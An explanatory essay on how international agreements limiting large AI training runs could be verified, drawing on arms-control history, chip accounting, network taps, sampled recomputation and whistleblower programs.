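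The countries could reduce this risk with stronger monitoring, but only until its drawbacks for one of them outweighed that country's gains from the agreement. Under the paper's formulas, the strongest monitoring that both would accept has about a 49 percent chance of discovering the project within 12 months. If the time available for discovery fell below about seven months and nothing else changed, any monitoring strong enough to deter the project would be unacceptable to at least one country.

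### The risk of letting inspectors see more

An inspector who could read an operator's code, data and logs would recognize far more violations. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why governments often refuse such access even when they are complying. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring meets what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency and security requirements. The transparency requirement is that inspectors see enough to detect cheating. The security requirement is that they don't see so much that their own government would rather exploit the information in a war or an arms race than keep the agreement.

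How much inspectors need to see depends on what a cheater could gain. Leaving out the discounting of future benefits, the condition for deterring a secret effort is:

**[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × value of the deal ≥ λ × gain from success − cost of the effort**

Here λ is the chance that the effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes it. Suppose λ is 10 percent, the deal is worth 10 units to the potential cheater, success is worth 50, and the effort costs 1. To deter cheating, monitoring then has to expose the effort at least a third of the time. If success is worth 100, the required chance of exposure rises to 89 percent. A government that expected a decisive advantage from one training run would therefore need very close monitoring.

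The requirement for AI may be stricter. Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone learns immediately when a secret effort succeeds, because the state wants to use its new strength in bargaining, but a government could keep a finished AI model secret. They also leave out false alarms, and note that a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more likely.

The two requirements conflicted badly in Iraq. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspections because it feared for Saddam Hussein's safety while the United States was trying to organize his overthrow. He lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the weapons programs was also in charge of his personal security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996.

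Britain had a similar fear between the world wars. It opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how little war material it had. The great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could easily see being built, but they reached no agreement on aircraft or armies.

In the INF Treaty negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it could not accept them at its own sites. It later proposed access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The sensor could rely on a physical difference between banned and permitted missiles. AI chips are physically the same whether the work they run is banned or permitted, so an equivalent device would have to examine the workload.

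Baker notes that nuclear inspectors can verify compliance without seeing much of the valuable research behind the technology. AI inspectors might need at least limited access to source code, hardware or the models themselves.

### Where Vaynman and Volpe place AI

In 2023, Vaynman and Volpe proposed a theory of which technologies make this conflict worst. They start with distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses. When it is low, inspectors need to see more. Distinguishability depends on what the technology looks like, whether military and civilian versions develop along separate paths, how governments deploy it, and how quickly an owner could convert one version into the other.

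What an inspection reveals also depends on the technology's integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the economy use it. When integration is high, a visit reveals more about things unrelated to the agreement. Inspectors at a civilian drone factory, for example, could learn how quickly the country could build military drones in a war.

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies with which states have armed themselves. Some changed category over time, so there are 29 cases:

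| Technology | Cases | Examples | Prospects for an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970 | Best |
| Easy to distinguish, wide use | 16 | Warships, artillery | Modest, with little or restricted inspection |
| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Modest, with intrusive inspection |
| Hard to distinguish, wide use | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology since 1953 | Worst, a "dead zone" |

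A technology can move from one category to another, as rockets did. Talks on freezing the number of ballistic missiles failed in 1964. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, and the Soviet Union rejected the inspections that the United States wanted. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centers. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

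Coe and Vaynman credit the agreement to better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets had become easier to tell apart. Both changes probably helped. If better satellites alone would have been enough, better instruments might also be enough for data centers. Otherwise, engineers might have to redesign AI hardware so that permitted and forbidden work look different.

By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and satellites had many military and commercial uses. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration said it could not verify a complete ban, and that inspections might reveal secrets about other American space systems.

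Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. They think outsiders would need to see an AI system's inner workings to tell whether it was military, and that governments would refuse because the same algorithms might reveal secrets about other weapons or products. They suggest that states agree on how to use AI instead of limiting what AI they have. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

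### Does the prediction fit an agreement on computation?

Nuclear technology is a good reason not to treat this prediction as final. Vaynman and Volpe also classify its military and civilian uses as hard to tell apart, but they argue that inspections were acceptable because the technology has a narrow range of uses. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but they mentioned no security risk beyond the civilian nuclear program. By this theory, the lack of a clear difference between permitted and forbidden work does not rule out an agreement on AI. The greater obstacle is how much else an inspection would reveal.

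Chemistry is closer to AI in this respect, because civilian chemical plants are everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe still place it in the narrow category, since chemical weapons had only a small military role. Wide civilian use did not prevent inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, though the treaty limits them after industry pressed negotiators to protect its trade secrets. But AI also has many military uses, and governments guard military secrets more closely than commercial ones.

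The prediction also covers technologies that the evidence does not. The dataset includes weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but leaves out components, manufacturing methods and technologies that improve other weapons, such as electricity. AI chips and most military uses of AI would therefore be excluded. Vaynman and Volpe say that adding such technologies would appear to strengthen their case, because most are widely used, hard to distinguish and not covered by any agreement. They left them out partly because states had little reason to limit them, so the absence of agreements proves little. With these exclusions, the dataset has five cases in the dead zone. One of them, biotechnology, did produce a treaty, but Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for the theory because nobody could verify it properly.

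Most importantly, their conclusion concerns distinguishing military AI from civilian AI by examining algorithms. The agreement Daley proposes does not depend on a model's purpose. Its inspectors would have to recognize training and add up the computation used in each run, but they could do both without understanding the algorithm.

A rule based on a count of operations is easier to check but cruder, because the count is only a rough guide to danger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests, as a hypothesis for researchers to test, that computing power may be a better guide to specific risks in military AI than in AI generally.

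Baker is more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes his view that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has managed. Vaynman and Volpe's theory is a more convincing case against a ban on military AI than against declaring large training runs. But even inspectors who only count computation could learn a great deal that a government wants to hide.

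### Separating the signal from the secret

Daley uses Vaynman and Volpe's comparison when he places AI computing between missile silos and biology. A large cluster is as visible as a silo, but visiting one could reveal far more. An inspector checking a training run might learn how quickly a country can mobilize its chips, where its bottlenecks are, which sites serve its intelligence agencies and how a leading laboratory organizes its research.

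Daley says the engineering task is to "separate the compliance signal from the secret". He wants monitoring systems to have what he calls filterability. Such a system would produce the answer to the agreed question and as little else as possible. The inspected state could check what inspectors had collected, kept and passed on, so it would not have to trust them to ignore what they saw. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that this would work across a whole system against a hostile government.

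Existing treaties have a simpler version called managed access, in which the inspected state negotiates what inspectors see at a sensitive site. During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors into only a random selection of rooms. It may also restrict the analysis of a sample to whether particular chemicals are present. This restriction works as a filter, because inspectors learn whether the sample contains sarin without learning the recipe for a company's new product.

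Managed access is harder to use in a data center. Operators of a chemical plant can switch off their screens without hiding nerve agent in the pipes, but data center operators who logged off their computers would hide the workload that inspectors had come to check. Covering some of the racks would not work well either, because the forbidden training run might be on them. Managed access could protect secrets while inspectors counted chips, but checking a workload without revealing secrets would require a test that gave only a yes or no answer and that both sides trusted.

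Even simple answers can reveal a lot over time. Daley points out that a long series of compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine this information with satellite images and data on hiring and shipping, or save it for a better AI system to analyze later. Vaynman (*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, 2021) had already cautioned that technology that improves monitoring does not always make arms control easier.

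Daley expects these problems to make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain that the government is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more inspections, which increase the fear of spying.

Nuclear test ban talks stalled over similar issues in 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. Daley stresses that each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, rather than a technical calculation. The two sides could not agree on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections.

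### Who would inspect?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 methods of checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time and used inspectors from an international organization about 5 percent of the time. Treaties with many members used such inspectors 47 percent of the time.

The dataset shows which arrangements governments accepted, not how well they worked, and it cannot include treaties that failed because nobody would accept inspections. It still suggests that the joint secretariat in Daley's agreement between the United States and China would be unusual. The more common arrangement would put each country's inspectors in the other's data centers, and fears of spying would be greatest under that arrangement. Coe and Vaynman think a neutral inspectorate could ease those fears if both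 sides trusted it, but the CIA reportedly infiltrated the UN's inspection teams in Iraq.

International organizations were eight to nine times as likely as individual states to use remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's cameras and seals. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose a new AI organization that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites when the data looked unusual or a member requested a visit.

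Staffing inspections would be difficult. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors who did not understand the newest training methods would be less likely to recognize a violation, and visiting more sites would not make up for that.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want some inspections to start automatically. Under existing treaties, a challenge inspection usually requires one government to accuse another, and governments have not done so when the suspect had a powerful ally. An automatic trigger would avoid this problem but produce false alarms. If it tested each of the 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks once a month and had a 1 percent false-alarm rate, it would trigger about 12 inspections a year even if nobody cheated. Governments could probably accept that if an alarm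 led only to a visit under agreed rules, but they would be much less likely to accept it if an alarm led directly to sanctions.

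## What can take the place of a signature?

Governments can write rules that make evidence incriminating even when its physical properties alone would not. If an agreement requires states to declare every large AI cluster, an undeclared cluster is a violation whatever its chips are computing. If operators must also keep records that nobody can alter later, a missing or false entry is a violation too. Inspectors would then spend most of their effort checking whether declarations and records are complete and true, and much less of it trying to recognize training from outside.

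In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and his co-authors divide this job in two. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work was what the operator reported, and that nobody did a large amount of undeclared work at a known data center or a hidden one. Baker's team proposes six layers of evidence:

| Layer | Source of the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Chips log their own activity | Requires trust in the chips and their suppliers |
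| Network taps | Devices copy the data that passes between chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters check whether the recorded work adds up | Probably needs separate, trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions between accounts | Depends on how well staff can lie |
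| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily check it |

The team thinks a full version of any one layer could verify compliance and describes the layers as largely independent. If three layers each missed 30 percent of violations and their failures were independent, only 2.7 percent would escape all three. But the taps and the sensors may both rely on small computing clusters to analyze the data, and a flaw in those clusters could defeat both.

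### When secrecy is itself a violation

Daley's agreement prohibits undeclared training runs. A stricter agreement could also prohibit undeclared clusters themselves, much as the NPT does with unsafeguarded nuclear plants.

Declarations also help at known sites, because they commit a government to a specific account that inspectors can test. Iraq's claim that its growth medium was for hospitals gave UNSCOM such an account. An AI operator would do the same if it declared which model it was running, on which chips and for how long.

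The rule must specify which hardware it covers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes that an H100 costs about $40,000, so a rule on AI chips would not cover phones or laptops. Hundreds of smaller chips could in theory match one H100, but communication delays and limited memory make them far less useful than their combined speed suggests.

Scher and Thiergart consider excluding sites with only a few AI chips. But a state could spread one training run across several sites, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small ones. Inspections would then cover many more operators, which would mean more honest mistakes.

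### Counting chips from the factory onward

A declaration rule does not find hidden chips, so inspectors also need a way to notice that some are missing. They could use a balance like the one for nuclear material:

**chips unaccounted for = first inventory + deliveries − verified removals − latest count**

Chips should be easier to count than uranium because they are discrete objects, but they have no equivalent of an isotope ratio to show where they came from, and their labels can be false. In written testimony to a US House committee, Gregory Allen cited a report that smugglers who heard of an upcoming inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other servers. An inspector who checked only the labels would not have detected the substitution.

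A chip could instead identify itself with a secret digital key. Scher and Thiergart describe how it could also show roughly where it is by answering signals from several servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometers of the server. But anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place, and many existing chips would need an additional processor.

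Even a small counting error could leave enough chips unaccounted for to do many large training runs. By the earlier estimate, about 8,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. The ownership data that Koopmanschap and Barten cite cover 20.2 million AI chips. If all of those chips were equally fast, a 1 percent error would miss 202,000 of them, enough for 25 such runs a year.

The first inventory is the hardest part because, although new chips come from a handful of factories that inspectors could watch, millions of older ones are already in use, and some have moved illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of the country's computing capacity. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000. The rest is an estimate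 of undetected smuggling, so inspectors could not simply subtract it from the balance.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, enough to buy only about 335 chips at $40,000 each. Reconstructing a whole country's stock from individual shipments would take a very long time.

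Although smuggling chips into China broke American export rules, China could still declare them when an AI agreement began. The agreement could encourage this by promising not to punish the chips' owners. Any chips left undeclared would gradually become a smaller share of the world's total as factories made new ones, but they could still carry out a training run of a fixed size.

Chip accounting would cover only one part of the AI supply chain, but *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that strict control over even one part can be useful.

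### Records that nobody can rewrite

The power swings and network traffic of a training run disappear when it ends, so someone has to record evidence of them during the run. This is hard to do without giving a rival the operator's models or its customers' data.

One solution relies on a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can reconstruct an ordinary file from its hash or find a second file with the same hash. An operator can therefore give inspectors the hash today and keep the file. If inspectors ask for the file a year later, they can check whether the operator has altered it.

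Cankaya designs a system around this idea in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper from June 2026. Optical fibers carry data into and out of each group of servers. A splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibers fused together, sends a copy of the light to a device called a network tap. The tap calculates hashes of the traffic and sends them to both the inspectors and the operator. The operator keeps the traffic itself and recalculates the hashes from its own copy to make sure the tap is sending nothing else.

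Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random. The operator feeds the matching traffic into an isolated room at its site. The room contains two sets of computers, one that the operator trusts and one that the inspectors trust. Both sets compare the traffic with the hashes, repeat the computation and check whether it was permitted. A result leaves the room only if both sets produce it, and it normally reveals only that the sample passed.

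An operator fails the test if it cannot produce the traffic or if the traffic it produces does not match the hash. If repeating the computation gives a different answer from the recorded one, either the record is false or something has malfunctioned, and the inspectors investigate.

Cankaya uses two sets of computers because rival states are unlikely to trust the same complex chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits, and that the change is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. But both sides can examine a glass splitter under a microscope.

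A government may still fear that the inspectors' computers will leak what they process. In Cankaya's design, the operator relays every outgoing signal and can remove hidden messages, such as those encoded in the timing of light pulses. An inspector's computer could still leak one bit through each deliberate fault, so the two sides would agree on a maximum number of faults.

Such limits could protect an operator's models much better than its ideas. If a hidden leak carried 1,000 bits a second, copying a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take about 250 years, but copying a 10-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let somebody prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, might eventually replace the isolated room, but Cankaya does not yet consider them mature enough.

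### How a small sample catches a large lie

Inspectors can repeat a small random sample of a data center's recorded work, since repeating all of it would require a second data center. A small sample can work because hiding a large training run would leave false entries throughout the record.

Suppose the operator of the 100,000-chip site carries out the 29-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP and records it as customer inference. In a year, the site's chips work for 876 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. The forbidden run takes about 69 million of these, so 7.9 percent of the entries are false. Inspectors pick chip-hours at random and repeat the recorded work:

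**chance of catching the lie = 1 − (1 − share of false entries × chance that a check exposes one)^(number of checks)**

| Chip-hours checked | If every check of a false entry exposes it | If half do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 33% |
| 56 | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | More than 99.9% | 98% |

Inspectors need to check only 56 of 876 million chip-hours for a 99 percent chance of detection. Splitting the run equally among ten sites of this size would not help the operator much, because inspectors would have the same overall chance with 58 checks at each site. Sampling chip-hours this way is much better than looking at the racks in a server hall.

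An operator trying to forge an entry would normally have to do the computation anyway, because the entry passes only if repeating the computation gives the recorded answer. A chip that spent an hour producing a convincing record of inference could not have spent that hour on secret training.

An operator might be able to forge records with less effort by computing an answer once and entering it many times, or by exaggerating how long a job took. Baker's team outlines ways to account for duplicated operations, but lists detecting code and data designed to fool a partial check as an open research problem. Extra checks would not help against a forgery that always worked.

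The operator could also leave the run out of the record and say that the chips were idle or broken. Inspectors would therefore have to compare the recorded work with everything the chips could have done, which Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting". To rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the operator would have to account for more than 92 percent of the year's chip-hours at this site, or more than 99.2 percent at a site ten times as large. Power meters could help by showing whether supposedly idle chips were busy.

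Honest entries can fail too, because a repeated computation does not always match the original. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round the results differently. Cankaya cites a system called Verde, which controls the order of operations and has produced identical results on several NVIDIA chips. If 1 percent of honest checks still failed, 56 checks would have a 43 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. But inspectors could repeat a failed check using the operator's stored traffic, whereas they cannot recheck a power swing that nobody recorded.

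A patient cheater might cause harmless faults until inspectors learned to ignore them. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either technical error or malice. Without agreed steps, a technical mismatch could lead to the same kind of political argument as a suspicious soil sample. Cankaya has not worked out what the steps would be.

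### Making training impractical

Inspectors could have a data center wired so that its chips can hardly be used for training, instead of trying to detect training. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. That connection would be fast enough for prompts and answers but too slow for training gradients. Inspectors would have to examine the cables but would not need to see any code.

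If each group can send 10 megabytes a second, sending the gradients of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours. A whole training step might otherwise take ten seconds, so ordinary training would be far too slow to be practical.

Newer methods would slow training much less. The training run for Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, exchanged updates only every 30 steps and compressed them by a factor of 146. With the same method, each group training a trillion-parameter model would spend about 46 minutes sending data for every five minutes of computing, which would slow training roughly tenfold. But Covenant-72B used only about 20 copies of the model, and a frontier run might need thousands. Nobody knows how well the method would work at that scale.

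A state could also divide the work between a declared site and a hidden one. In reinforcement learning, the declared chips could attempt millions of problems, which is ordinary inference, and send their answers to a smaller hidden cluster that updated the model. The hidden cluster would have to send the updates back, so inspectors would need to limit data entering the declared site as well, which would be awkward for services that process video.

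Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo, an engineering company, has built a prototype that limits traffic from a single tray of chips. Inspectors could also require operators to wipe the chips' memory regularly to keep a partly trained model from building up there. In Amodo's first test, wiping one rack took about a day and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched, so this method needs much more work.

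### Chips that report on themselves

The most detailed evidence could come from the chips. Many already have some relevant security features, such as secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved software at startup. Another, confidential computing, protects data while the chip is using it and can certify which program is running. Baker's team thinks chips with suitable features could log traces of their work for confidential analysis, and that this might eventually have the smallest margin of error of any layer.

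Inspectors would have to trust those logs, though the inspected state might have designed the chip, made it or had years to tamper with it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against government tampering as an open problem, along with protection of the chip owner's secrets.

Scher and Thiergart describe a compromise in which a separate secure processor sits beside each AI chip and compares the chip's memory with the declared work. An enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Cankaya is more skeptical and advises researchers to give much less priority to building complex chips that two rival states could both trust. Cankaya's advice seems safer for an agreement between the United States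 and China, because network taps do not require either side to trust the other's chips.

### The people who know

Staff can reveal a hidden site or a false record even if no instrument has detected it. In Iraq and the Soviet Union, defectors and former weapons scientists exposed much of what inspectors could not find. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work well, while Baker's team considers their effectiveness unclear.

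A secret training run is much more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, a project with 200 such people has an 87 percent chance of exposure within the year, and one with 20 has an 18 percent chance. A government could also reduce the risk to 18 percent by choosing 200 especially loyal people, each with only a 0.1 percent chance of reporting the run.

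An agreement could raise these chances by giving staff a confidential way to report to foreign inspectors and protecting those who use it. Baker's team wants this reporting limited to narrowly defined violations, so that employees could reveal a secret training run without disclosing other state or company secrets. Interviews could also help, because a false account is harder to maintain when inspectors question dozens of people separately. The team also raises the possibility of better lie detectors, but warns that governments could abuse them.

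These programs need little new technology, so governments could start them before the technical layers are ready. But they may become less useful if AI systems do so much of the engineering that a secret project needs only a few trusted people.

### How much could a state hide?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Under the plan, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move nearly all of those into data centers that both could audit. In a supplement on covert projects, the group estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

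The forecasters see an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies within this range. They assume that China starts competently diverting chips a year before the deal, and that the United States carries out its part of the plan competently. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, puts the traceable share at 98.5 percent. Most chips are in data centers that are too large and use too much power to hide, and investigators would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC.

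The estimate is a judgment about a situation that has never occurred. Epoch AI's smuggling figures are a reason for some caution, although the smuggling happened without any agreement letting American inspectors into Chinese data centers. The word "unambiguous" also matters, because the United States might strongly suspect a hidden project and still be unable to convince anyone else.

A small percentage of the world's chips can still be a large number. In the group's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so 0.1 to 1.4 percent would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. In one version of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000. At the speeds assumed earlier, those 500,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in six days, so even very good chip accounting could not enforce a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

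But it could keep a cheater far behind everyone else. About half of the 200 million would go to legal AI research, giving legal researchers about 200 times as much computing power as the hidden project. Astral Codex Ten reports that the group expects a hidden project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

That forecast depends heavily on how quickly algorithms improve. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given result every year, work that now takes 8,000 chips would take 1,000 after three years. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic, who wants strict limits on publishing AI research, argued that researchers might discover an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Another participant replied that if American and Chinese officials supervised each other's laboratories, both governments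 would learn of such an algorithm and could secretly use it.

The group proposes slowing research on algorithms so that most progress comes from additional chips. A hidden project could copy a published algorithm but not the chips in an audited data center. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, objects that the extra hardware would be "dry tinder" if the agreement collapsed. One participant would rather restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. But if there were fewer legal chips, hidden chips would make up a larger share of the total.

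MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* is more confident, concluding that a secret run spread over many small sites would be highly unlikely to stay secret if several detection methods were used together. That conclusion becomes less plausible as the number of chips needed falls. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once a dangerous AI can be trained on a university laboratory's hardware, rivals who don't trust each other can no longer make a pause agreement work.

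### Tools and politics

The technical methods are not ready for use between rival states. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system that combines network taps with repeated computation, but the system covers only one rack of H200 chips. Over 100 researchers and engineers discussed these methods in California last May, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology should take one to two years to prepare. The blog's author has recommended grants to organizations developing it.

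An agreement to pause training would not necessarily have to wait for verification tools. In the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, suggests that if governments agreed to a pause now, they would probably have to switch data centers off and use inspectors and satellites to make sure they stayed off. Verification tools would then allow operators to switch the data centers back on. The tools would be valuable because a shutdown, though easier to check than a workload, costs far more.

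Panda and McKeon see politics as the main obstacle. The history of arms control offers considerable support for this view, since governments have rejected inspections that were technically possible. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, agrees that better verification alone is unlikely to persuade governments to slow AI down. But if leaders became convinced that the risks were extreme, they might have little time, and tools already built and tested could make an agreement possible.

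Some people in the industry want that work to begin now. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Experts told Fortune (2026) that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would gain ground. Scher and Thiergart argue that effective verification has helped bring about agreements in the past, so technical progress may make political agreement easier.

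Even with better tools, governments would have to decide how sure inspectors must be. *Verification for International AI Governance* lists this among its political tradeoffs, and the same question divided the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1963 test ban talks. Negotiators of an AI agreement could calculate that 56 random checks give a 99 percent chance of catching a particular false record, but they would still have to decide whether 99 percent was enough.
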